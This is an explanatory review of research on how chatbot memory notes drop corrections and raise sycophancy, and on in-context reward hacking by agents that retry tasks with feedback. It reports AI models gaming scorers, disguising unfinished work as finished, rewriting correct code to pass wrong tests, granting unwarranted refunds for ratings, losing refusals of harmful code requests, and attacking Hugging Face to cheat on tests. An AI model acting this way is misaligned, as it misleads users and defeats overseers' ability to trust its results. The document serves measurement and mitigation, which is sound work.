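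## Finding and correcting the errors that memory adds

A memory system can keep a user's false belief but lose the correction the chatbot gave in the same conversation. The next conversation starts with the belief in the context but without the correction.

Experiments on this problem show that stored notes change later answers, which is only one part of the feedback loop. They fill the memory once and then test the answers, with no real users who read an answer and return with a stronger belief, so they don't show a belief growing over many sessions.

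### Four steps from one conversation to the next

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the usual design as

M = Extract(D)

y = G(q, Retrieve(q, M))

D is the past conversations, M is the stored notes, q is the new question, G is the language model, and y is its answer. In practice, there are four steps.

1. Extraction: a language model reads the conversation and writes short notes about the user.
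2. Storage: the software saves the notes, and may merge them with older ones or replace them.
3. Retrieval: when the user asks something new, the software looks for notes that seem related.
4. Insertion: the software puts those notes into the context with the question, sometimes with instructions on how to use them.

Consumer chatbots often skip the retrieval step. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT may write its notes during a conversation, and Claude writes them at the end. Part of this account comes from people who got the chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, so the details may have changed. With this design, a false note is in the context of every conversation, whatever the subject.

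*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of the notes that commercial systems write. In one, a simulated mother tells a chatbot that changing a diaper can wait. She concedes that prompt changes matter for the baby's skin, but still thinks a short delay does no harm. Mem0, a memory service that developers can add to their products, turned this conversation into a single note about a busy mom who thinks a change can wait if the baby isn't upset. The note left out her concession and everything the chatbot had told her. A model then had to choose what a parent should do on noticing a smell while loading her baby into the car. It had chosen correctly without the note, but switched to the wrong answer when given it.

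Here the correction was lost during extraction, but a correction can also fail later. The software may store it and then fail to retrieve it, perhaps because the new question shares words with the belief but not with the correction. Or the model may receive both the belief and the correction, with nothing to show which is right.

### A whole conversation compared with a few notes

To measure the effect, Bensal and colleagues built a test called MIST from 398 multiple-choice questions about science and medicine and 200 about everyday moral choices. For each question, a language model generated a plausible misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two copies of a model then simulated a conversation, writing up to four messages each. One played a user who held to the misconception, and the other played an assistant who politely corrected it.

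The tested model answered each question in five conditions: with no context, after the full conversation, and with notes from each of three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The main measure was

Sycophancy = P(yᵢ = yᵢ* | yᵢ⁰ = ŷᵢ)

Here yᵢ⁰ is the model's first answer to question i, given without context, ŷᵢ is the correct answer, yᵢ* is the wrong answer that fits the misconception, and yᵢ is the model's answer in the condition under test. A rate of 40% means the model switched to the planted wrong answer on 40% of the questions it first answered correctly.

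These are the results for GPT-5.2, averaged over five runs:

| What the model received with the question | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy, moral | Sycophancy, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 94.8% | 1.3% |
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 78.6% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 62.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 3.5% |

The first row shows how often GPT-5.2 switched when it answered the same question again. GPT-5.2 first got about 190 of the moral questions right. It switched to the planted answer on about 11 of these after the full conversation, and on about 78 with Mem0's notes. Those notes averaged only 47 tokens per question, or a sentence or two, but caused far more switches than the whole conversation they came from.

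The other four models showed the same pattern on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 went from 16.2% to 69.8%. A model that rejects a user's false belief during a conversation may therefore still repeat that belief when it is given a note about it.

The effect on science questions was much smaller. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%, or from about 4 switched answers to 12. Memory made no meaningful difference on a separate set of mathematics questions. Bensal and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is strongest where questions are ambiguous and the model is less confident. Many beliefs about a colleague's motives or the meaning of a coincidence involve such questions.

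Some moral answers that the test marks as wrong are debatable. In one question, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the test counts standing up to him as correct and running away as wrong. The question is also about what "the user" should do, so a model might reasonably take a note about the user's values into account. This probably inflates the 41.2%, but it can't easily explain the gap between the notes and the full conversation, because the user states the same values in both.

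The conversations are also artificial, although crowd workers found most of them at least partly realistic (90% of the science sample and 76% of the moral sample, compared with 94% of real chats). Every conversation was about the same question asked later, whereas a false note in a real memory store would usually be among many unrelated ones.

Bensal and colleagues, who all work for the AI company Writer, tested the three services in March 2026 with default settings and without help from the vendors. Later versions may behave differently.

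### Why a correction may not reach the notes

To find out whose words the notes preserve, Bensal and colleagues changed how the user and the assistant behaved in the original conversation. These are GPT-5.2's sycophancy rates on moral questions:

| Original conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees with the false belief | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
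| Assistant firmly corrects it, user persists | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant firmly corrects it, user accepts | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had agreed with the user or corrected them. Correcting the user did help with Zep, whose notes include some of what the assistant wrote.

When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. In these conversations, the simulated users admitted their mistake and restated the correct view, so the software could extract the correction from the user's own messages. Someone who changes their mind during a chat could do the same before closing it. A person in a delusional spiral probably won't, so the users who most need the correction are the most likely to have it missing from memory.

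Bensal and colleagues also swapped parts of the system. They gave GPT-5.2 either the notes or the full conversation, and presented each as a list of memories, with a minimal prompt, or in the format for earlier chat. The table shows sycophancy on moral questions. The last figure in the bottom row comes from the main experiment.

| Content | Presented as memories | Minimal prompt | Presented as earlier chat |
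|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| Full conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% | 5.7% |

Replacing the notes with the full conversation lowers the rate by 10 to 15 points in every format, which suggests that extraction is a cause. But presenting the same material as earlier chat instead of memories also lowers it, by 11 points for the notes and 16 for the conversation. Bensal and colleagues' claim that extraction is the primary cause is therefore stronger than these figures support for moral questions, where presentation matters about as much. On science questions, content matters more than presentation, although all the differences are small.

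The problem doesn't seem to be that the notes are short. When a language model summarised the conversations at many different lengths, the summaries always led to less sycophancy than the extracted notes, and shorter summaries weren't consistently worse. Even a short note can be fairly harmless if it includes the objection.

Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems and found a different pattern. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a sycophancy rate of 18.7% without memory, 32.7% with the full dialogue and 32.5% with memories extracted by Mem0. In this case, extraction made the model no more sycophantic than the full dialogue did.

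A likely reason is that the standard MIST conversations contain a correction that extraction can lose. The dialogues in MemSyco-Bench introduce a user's belief more casually, for instance as something they learned at school, and may contain no correction. The MIST results fit this explanation, since the full conversation was nearly three times as harmful when the assistant had agreed with the user as when it had objected. Keeping the full conversation therefore helps only if someone in it disagreed with the user.

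### Three remedies tested on Mem0

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, which had the highest sycophancy rates in most of their tests. They also checked whether each version could still recall facts, using 1,986 ten-choice questions about ten very long dialogues. These results average three runs, so the starting figure differs slightly from the one above.

| Version | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science | Factual recall |
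|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Cautionary prompt | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant turns kept | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summaries instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The cautionary prompt tells the model that the notes may contain opinions or misconceptions and aren't evidence for any answer. It is the easiest change to make because it leaves the stored notes alone. It was also the least effective change and the only one that reduced recall, though by just one point. The prompt can't restore objections that were lost during extraction.

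To keep the assistant's turns, the researchers relabelled every message as the user's before passing the conversation to Mem0. The corrections then reached the notes, but often as the user's own opinions. One note describes a user who thinks John should break up with Lisa by text but also believes that people should end relationships in person, which is what the assistant had argued. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend the change for real products because it gives the system false information about the user. They treat the result as evidence that corrective content helps even when the software attributes it to the wrong speaker.

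The prose summaries record what both the user and the assistant said. In one example, a user thinks that going to a work seminar with a cold shows dedication. Mem0's note records only the user's view, and the model switched to the wrong answer when given that note. The summary also includes the assistant's warning about burnout and spreading illness, and with it the model kept the right answer.

Bensal and colleagues advise against deploying the summaries as they stand, because the system can't update them. If someone changes their mind in March, the February summary remains, and contradictions accumulate as the history grows. The sycophancy test used one short conversation per question, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

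Even with summaries, the rate was about twice the 6.1% that GPT-5.2 had with the full conversation. The researchers think a better long-term solution is to extract both positions and label who held each one, but they didn't test this. All three remedies also need testing on systems other than Mem0.

Two other studies suggest that warnings and filters have drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When memory conflicted with evidence, this instruction raised performance by 31.6% with the full dialogue and 9.8% with a system called A-Mem. But it lowered performance by 13 to 21% on tasks where the model should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in all four set-ups they tried, so it isn't a reliable way to check a doubtful answer.

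*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of filtering or condensing retrieved notes before the model replies. The methods that reduced misuse of memory the most, by up to 20%, often also reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall reduced misuse by at most 6.7%.

### When the notes aren't about the question

Memory can also make a chatbot more agreeable without storing any false belief. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students asked an average of 90 questions each. A language model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

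The researchers gave these profiles to five models along with ten personal stories, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?". The stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and in every case the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

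A memory profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points, from 30% without any context. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 33 points, from 36%, and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 16 points, from 73%. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. Full conversations had much less effect than profiles on the three affected models, raising the rate by at most 12 points.

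These increases are less precise than they look. The equation behind them lets the effect of a profile vary with gender and political views, so each headline figure strictly describes only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals. The differences between groups weren't significant, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed large ones.

Jain and colleagues built the profiles with their own prompts, because developers can't test the memory features of commercial chatbots through the API. They also inserted each profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they suspect this instruction had more influence than the information about the user. Running the same instruction with an empty profile would test that. If they are right, correcting individual notes won't help much with this kind of sycophancy, and developers will need to change the instruction.

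The result still matters for a feedback loop because a user who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend may get a more approving answer when the chatbot has a profile of them, even if the profile doesn't mention the friend.

### What the newer benchmarks add

OP-Bench tests several ways a chatbot can overuse personal information. Its 1,700 items concern 20 users whose long dialogues come from an existing dataset. Hu and colleagues report that adding memory lowered models' overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1%. But fewer than a quarter of the items test sycophancy. The rest check whether a chatbot brings up personal details for no reason or keeps repeating itself, which can annoy users without reinforcing a false belief.

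On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory when users made false factual claims, and between 38 and 44 with the four memory methods. When users referred to past events that had never happened, its score fell from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with it. A memory system that leads a model to confirm invented events could be especially harmful in a loop, because the software might then save them as notes.

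Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems returned notes even when they were irrelevant to the question. The models' attention layers gave those notes more than twice as much weight per token as the question, but this doesn't prove that the notes caused the bad answers.

Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on their sycophancy samples. They searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, then tested the most effective ones on further models. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often memory causes sycophancy in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on the sycophancy samples, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on a separate set of questions where the notes were useful.

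Researchers already use these benchmarks to develop remedies. *Memadapter* (2026) uses all 1,550 items of MemSyco-Bench to test a method for countering memory-induced sycophancy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses PersistBench to compare organised memories with plain lists.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead relies on users' preferences between replies to learn how memory should shape a reply. This could reduce irrelevant personal remarks. The approach is riskier when false beliefs are involved, because in Anthropic's feedback data, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that distorted their beliefs.

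### Finding the note behind a bad answer

A replay test can also locate errors in memory. The steps are similar to those for a long conversation, except that the tester changes the notes and keeps the question the same.

1. Ask the question several times in new sessions with memory off.
2. Ask it again with the stored notes in place. If the answers get worse, memory is contributing.
3. Remove the note that seems most relevant and ask again.
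4. Put the note back with the missing correction added, and ask again.

Memory should stay frozen during the test. If the software saves something from each session, the later answers will depend on the earlier ones.

A developer who still has the original conversation can also use it in place of the notes. If the model answers well with the conversation but badly with the notes, either the notes have lost something or the memory prompt is adding pressure. The developer can tell which by presenting the conversation as a list of memories, as in the swaps above.

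Checking what the software retrieved is also worthwhile. Xiang and colleagues traced the errors of three memory systems with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and found that 61 to 62% occurred after the system had retrieved the right memory, so better search would not have prevented them. But on questions where memory conflicted with evidence, LightMem, one of the three systems, retrieved only the memory in 89% of cases, and the model never answered correctly.

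One possible safeguard is a filter trained to recognise dangerous notes. Bensal and colleagues tried to predict from the notes, the question or both whether a model would abandon a correct answer, and mostly did little better than chance. This is weak evidence against filters, because they tested on only a tenth of the data, about 20 moral questions. But the notes about diapers and seminars suggest why the task is hard. Each accurately describes what the user thinks and is harmful because of what it leaves out.

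### Correcting, deleting and expiring notes

Users who can see their stored notes should look for beliefs recorded as facts and for conclusions that the chatbot suggested first. A note that reads "thinks her sister is lying about the will" shows whose view it is, but if it reads "sister is lying about the will", a later chatbot has no sign that anyone disputes it.

Replacing an old note is safer than leaving it in place and adding a correction, which may not be enough. Xiang and colleagues tested preferences that users had since changed. Qwen3-8B with Mem0 was right 53% of the time when only the updated note was retrieved, and 26% when the old one was retrieved too. The two groups contained different questions, so the old notes may not account for the whole gap. A-Mem retrieved both versions in nearly every case, and Qwen3-8B was right 24% of the time with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right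 73% of the time with A-Mem, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

Deletion can remove signs of delusion that some models, such as GPT-5.2 in the Lee test, treat as a warning. For a user in crisis, a short note that records the user's belief and the concern about it may be safer than an empty memory.

An expiry date limits how long an uncorrected note can do harm. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called MemoryBank that imitates human forgetting, so that notes fade if nobody uses them and grow stronger if the software retrieves them often. This works well for an old address, but in a feedback loop it could preserve a harmful note, because a user who asks about the same conspiracy every night causes the software to keep retrieving it. For beliefs that someone could check, it makes more sense to base expiry on the time since the user last confirmed the note from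 an outside source.

Developers can also ask users to approve notes before saving them, as *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) proposes for future systems. Users would catch notes that misreport what they think, but a user with a delusion would agree with a note that repeats it.

Labelling who said what could help with both problems, especially if the note also records whether the disagreement was settled. A note about the seminar might read: "On 3 March the user argued for attending while ill. The assistant disagreed because of the risk to others. They did not agree." This takes more space than Mem0's version but far less than the conversation.

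Labels can fail, however. In one science example from Bensal and colleagues, the retrieved notes included the user's claim that smoking habits are similar across dietary groups, a statement contradicting it, and a note that the assistant had advised allowing for differences. The model still switched to the user's answer.

Jain and colleagues recommend that chatbots show which stored details they used for each reply and let users choose how much to personalise. A user who saw that an answer about their marriage relied on a note from last month could then judge whether the chatbot was offering new support or repeating an old conversation.

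### Switching memory off

Turning memory off is the surest way to stop stored notes from returning, as long as the setting disables memory completely. Some settings might stop the software from writing new notes but let it keep using old ones. A product might also search past conversations directly, in which case the original conversation would still be searchable after a note was deleted.

Personal information can also come from outside the chatbot. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's search history, and that Meta's AI app can use activity from Facebook and Instagram. Someone who wants a fresh answer should check these connections too.

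A user can test whether a memory control works by telling the chatbot something harmless and distinctive, such as a plan to hold a party for a tortoise called Bernard, then asking in a new conversation what it knows about their plans. If the chatbot mentions the party, the user can delete the note or turn memory off and ask again in another new conversation. If the party still comes up, the control hasn't removed every path by which the detail reaches the chatbot. If it doesn't, the control may have worked, but the detail could also still be stored and simply not have been retrieved for that question.

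People who want to keep memory for ordinary tasks can turn it off for questions about disputed beliefs, relationships or their own health. They lose little if they can type the necessary facts into the question. They should also include the objections they have heard, or the question will be as one-sided as the saved note.

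## Measuring and reducing in-context reward hacking by agents

An agent with frozen weights can still get better at earning a high score. It attempts a task, reads a score or comment, and tries again with both the attempt and the feedback in its context. Attempt number t is then a draw from

π_θ(· | x, a₀, r₀, a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, a₀ is the first attempt and r₀ is the feedback on it. The weights θ never change, but each attempt adds evidence about what the scorer rewards. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, call this in-context reinforcement learning, and so does a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

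Often this works well, as when an agent reads an error message and fixes its program. It goes wrong when the score stops tracking what it stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where r* is the true value of output y for task x, and r̃ is its proxy score. Their main concern is training, which can push a model towards outputs that score better than they deserve. Repeated attempts can do the same within a single context. The term in-context reward hacking goes back to Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt (2024), who, as Jane Pan and colleagues describe their work, used simulated people to show that rewriting tweets for more engagement also made them more toxic.

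### Plotting the score against an independent measure

The basic test plots the proxy score the agent receives and the quality of its output against the number of attempts. Quality is judged by people or tests whose results never reach the agent. Side effects need a separate line, because a tweet can become more popular and better written while also becoming more abusive.

1. Save every attempt, including the first, together with the feedback the agent received.
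2. Shuffle the attempts and give them to independent raters. No rater should see two versions of the same piece of work or know how many attempts came before it.
3. Count side effects at every attempt, such as deleted files or harmful requests that the agent carried out.
4. Run the same number of attempts with no feedback in the context, to find out what extra attempts achieve by luck.

Some judges are generous from the start, so it helps to compare changes instead of raw marks. If S is the proxy score and Q the independent rating on the same scale, the divergence after t attempts is

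Dₜ = (Sₜ − S₀) − (Qₜ − Q₀)

If an agent's score rises from 6 to 8 while human ratings fall from 6.5 to 6, the divergence is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5 points. The divergence is also positive when ratings rise more slowly than the score, so it doesn't by itself show that the work got worse, and the change in ratings has to be checked too.

### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues made this comparison in a 2024 essay-editing experiment, with models that are now several generations old. The author model revised each of 23 human-written essays five times. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge in one set of runs, and GPT-4 was both in another.

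They also varied how much of the shared history each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations and so 92 sequences of essays for each model.

Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities rated the essays. Three of them marked each essay, and nobody marked two versions from the same sequence. A separate judge, using the same model and rubric, also marked the essays. It received one essay at a time with no history, and its marks never went back to the author.

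The GPT-3.5 judge inside the loop roughly agreed with people on the original essays but scored the edited ones much higher than people did. The separate judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. When the author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, the scores clearly diverged, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

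With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but less so, and human ratings rose in the later rounds. The rubric covered grammar, depth, detail and style. With GPT-3.5, human ratings kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar. For the other three, human ratings either stopped rising after one edit or declined.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge miss the same flaws because they are the same model, so the editing drifts towards essays that both overrate. Their separate judge is evidence against this, because a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 should also have overrated the essays if they had exploited errors built into the model. It seems more likely that the history changed how the judge marked, perhaps because the judge gave credit for changes it had suggested. Giving the judge a final essay with the history of a different essay would help to test this.

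The experiment covers the complete cycle, from edit to mark to next edit. Its weakest part is the comparison of histories. Each combination had only 23 essays, so the lack of a significant gap doesn't show that no gap exists.

### Repeated attempts can find strategies that single attempts miss

McKee-Reid and colleagues studied a different failure, in which an agent discovers a dishonest way to earn a high reward. In their tasks, the agent could earn a high reward only by gaming the task, for example by making unfinished work look finished. After a low reward, the agent had to write a reflection on how to do better. The attempt, the reward and the reflection stayed in the context for the next try, and the run ended when the agent succeeded or ran out of tries.

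On the task tested with the most models, GPT-4o-mini never found the dishonest route in 10,000 single attempts, but found it in 2% of runs with reflection. GPT-4o found it in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the rates for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview were as high as 97%, and the more capable models generally needed fewer rounds.

Extra attempts alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of at most about 0.03%. At that rate, an agent would need about 67 independent attempts to have a 2% chance of one success, but McKee-Reid and colleagues' runs across their whole set of tasks had five or ten. Something in the context must have helped, but the design doesn't separate the effects of the reward, the reflection and the earlier attempts.

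These rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. An honest agent could not earn a high reward on these tasks, and an agent that keeps failing has more reason to look for another way to earn it. The rates are also cumulative, so they can only rise with more attempts. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini managed through reflection alone to alter how the reward was calculated, which was the most serious form of gaming.

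### What newer models do when some tests are wrong

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 184 programming problems with a few visible tests and many hidden ones. They made two visible tests wrong by swapping their expected answers. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed, and it could revise the program up to eight times. The hidden tests were all correct, and the model never saw their results.

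The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Revisions so far | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.9% | 82.4% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 79.7% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 78.1% |

Claude's programs got worse over most of the run. On similar problems with correct tests, Claude kept improving, so repeated revision alone did not cause the decline. GPT-5 would change a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then often undo the change when the next message showed that a correct test now failed. Its loss was 7.4 points after seven revisions but 4.2 after eight, which is a good reason to plot every attempt instead of comparing only the first and last.

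Some of these failures look more like obedience than gaming, since a programmer who saw a test contradict their reading of the problem might reasonably conclude that they had misread it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the changes that made a program pass a wrong test. For most models, 40 to 70% of these changes made the program solve a different problem from the one assigned. Changes that added a special rule for a single test were fairly rare. The user gets a broken program either way, but a monitor that looks only for obvious cheating would miss most of these cases.

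The experiment is also harsher than the setting Chen and colleagues describe, in which a few tests are wrong and most are right. Each problem had only four visible tests, so half were wrong. A correct program could fail only the wrong tests, so all the feedback on it was misleading. The damage might be much smaller if one test in twenty were wrong.

Both models date from 2025. For newer models, the evidence comes mostly from tests that count how often a model games a task, not from plots of quality over repeated attempts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several of these tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark. It is unclear whether more capable models game tasks more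 often. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models gamed tasks less.

Results also differed between the essay and reflection experiments. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at editing, but the more capable models gamed the reflection tasks more. These findings are compatible because a capable model may judge work more accurately, which narrows the gap between score and quality, and also be better at finding loopholes, which widens it.

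### When agents learn from stored experience

Some agents save what they learned from one task and retrieve it for later ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents tend to follow their stored experience, so an error in one record can spread to later tasks. A correct record can also do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong kind of task.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that an agent's stored experience can make it less safe, even when that experience comes from harmless work. They had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spend three rounds on ordinary software problems and summarise the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its context, the agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code.

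The researchers then tested seven models in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote 40 histories in which an action had earned good ratings, and followed each with a new request for which that action was a bad choice. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent told them to breathe deeply because reassurance had earned good ratings before.

They also tried a simple remedy, a reminder that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself.

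| Measure | No stored experience | Stored experience | Stored experience with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe actions in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The reminder is easy to add and restored about 28% of the lost refusals, but it is not enough on its own because the agent still acts unsafely in half of such cases.

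The researchers tested the coding agent with and without the summaries, but not with the same amount of unrelated technical text, so some of the drop may come from a long coding context of any kind. The 40 cases test only one step in the loop, from stored experience to action, because the agents had not produced the histories themselves.

Shao and colleagues followed a complete loop in one simulation. A customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, saving its experience as it went. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

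With only ten test requests at each point, the timing is approximate, and another run might go differently. But this run shows how one rewarded mistake can quickly change an agent's behaviour. An operator who tests such an agent once before launch, or once a month, could easily miss the change.

### When a search program does the optimising

A feedback loop can form even if the agent never reads its own scores. A search program can generate many candidates with a frozen model, rate them with an automatic scorer, and build new candidates from the best ones. The program carries the feedback from one round to the next, and it can run far more attempts than would fit in one context window.

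Even in a well-behaved search, the best-scoring candidate's score will tend to overstate its quality. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of 20 candidates will score about 2.6 points above average, half from quality and half from error. The best-scoring of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average, with the same split. So as the search continues, quality improves, but the gap between score and quality grows. Quality can stall if a few candidates have very large errors, because the search will tend to pick those. It can fall if whatever raises the score also makes the work worse.

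Shao and colleagues tested AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. A workflow here is a fixed series of prompts and steps around a model. Over 20 rounds, AFlow proposed changes, ran each version on programming problems, and used the results to decide what to try next. The weights of the underlying model, Qwen2.5-72B, stayed the same.

The best workflow generated three solutions to each problem and chose one. Although this design looked harmless, the workflow refused only 5.6% of requests for harmful code, compared with 36.3% for the single-step workflow that the search had started from. It carried out 83.1% of the harmful requests, up from 54.4%.

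Shao and colleagues noticed that the selection step preferred more detailed solutions, which could be more harmful. Choosing among several attempts could also explain the drop in refusals. If each of three independent attempts has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step prefers any program to a refusal, the system would refuse only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). Repeated attempts at the same request usually agree more often than independent ones would, so the close match with 5.6% may be partly luck. Still, refusals could become rare without any part of the system learning anything about harmful requests. The scorer gave credit for working programs and never tested whether the system still refused when it should.

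### Finding where the score goes wrong

The right remedy depends on why the score is too high. A good first step is to have a fresh copy of the judge, with no history, score the final version. If the score drops to about the level of the human ratings, as it did with GPT-3.5, the history is inflating it. If the score stays high while people rate the work poorly, the judge is missing flaws that people notice, and a fresh copy will miss them too. If people who apply the written criteria also give high scores but users are unhappy, the criteria need to change.

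Separating the histories of author and judge addresses the first of these problems. In the simplest version, the judge sees only the current draft and the rubric. Pan and colleagues never tried this inside the loop, where the judge always saw at least one earlier round. Even in their runs with unequal histories, author and judge both saw the most recent round. The accuracy of their separate judge suggests that removing the history would improve the marks, but a judge that can't see its earlier advice might ask the author to undo changes it requested.

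The results with separate histories concern the gap between the judge's marks and human ratings, which closes when the judge stops inflating its marks, even if the essays are no better. An operator needs the human ratings themselves to find out whether the essays improve.

Using a different model as the judge may help with the judge's blind spots, but Pan and colleagues always used the same model in both roles. Wang and colleagues note that AI feedback carries over the supervising model's blind spots, so two models trained on similar data may have similar blind spots. Other kinds of checks, such as running the code or looking up the cited sources, are less likely to share them.

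### Keeping one evaluator out of the loop

A held-out evaluator scores the agent's work but never gives the agent feedback. The hidden tests in the programming experiment and the human raters in the essay experiment had this role. Their scores revealed the decline but did not stop it, so an operator has to act on such results to reduce harm.

Operators could use the held-out evaluator to choose which attempt to keep, always including the first attempt as a candidate. In the programming experiment with wrong tests, both Claude and GPT-5 did best on average before making any revisions, so keeping only the latest version would usually have meant discarding a better program. None of these studies measured how much quality such selection would recover.

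Choosing the version with the highest score also makes that score less trustworthy. If six versions are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The chosen version therefore needs a new evaluation before anyone reports its quality. An evaluator that has picked winners for months may also need replacing, since the agent's designers will have adapted to it.

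### Limiting the number of attempts

Capping the number of attempts is simple. In the programming experiments with correct tests, a Qwen3 model that Chen and colleagues had trained for this kind of work solved 46.6% of problems before revising, 55.8% after three revisions and 56.9% after eight, so a cap of three revisions would have kept almost 90% of the improvement.

With two wrong tests, however, Claude lost 8.4 of its eventual 17.7 points on the first revision, so a cap of three revisions would have reduced the damage only modestly. A single bad episode can also be enough to cause harm, as with the refund agent. Limiting attempts therefore works best when harm builds up gradually, and it can't replace checking the feedback.

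The cap should depend on the task and the model. In the essay experiment, people saw little benefit from GPT-3.5's edits after the first one, except in grammar, so for that model one round of comments followed by a separate grammar check might have worked as well as five rounds. With GPT-4, human ratings rose in the later rounds, so stopping after one edit could have lost some improvement. An operator can find a suitable limit by running a sample of tasks for longer than planned and noting when the independent measure of quality stops improving.

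### Measuring side effects before they spread

Side effects often fall outside what the score and quality ratings measure. AFlow's search would have looked successful on any graph of programming performance. Running a small set of harmful requests every few rounds could have revealed the loss of refusals much earlier.

Once a side effect is measured, the search can also reject any candidate that exceeds a set limit. If the side effect were only added to the score, a large enough gain in performance could outweigh it. Shao and colleagues did not test such a limit. They added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the step that chose between solutions, and the share of harmful requests the system carried out fell only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

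Measurements should include effects outside the agent's own task. Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had to take. The attack harmed people who had no part in the test, and rating the models' answers would not have detected that harm. Logs of network connections, file changes and spending can reveal some of these harms, even if nobody predicted them.

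### Correcting the written specification

Sometimes the judge applies the written criteria correctly, but the criteria are flawed. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) had models repair their own instructions in four steps.

1. The model writes a response under the flawed rubric.
2. It explains how the response meets the rubric.
3. With all of this in its context, it rewrites the rubric.
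4. It writes a new response from the task and the new rubric alone.

The last step includes a partial reset, since the original response and its justification are no longer in the context.

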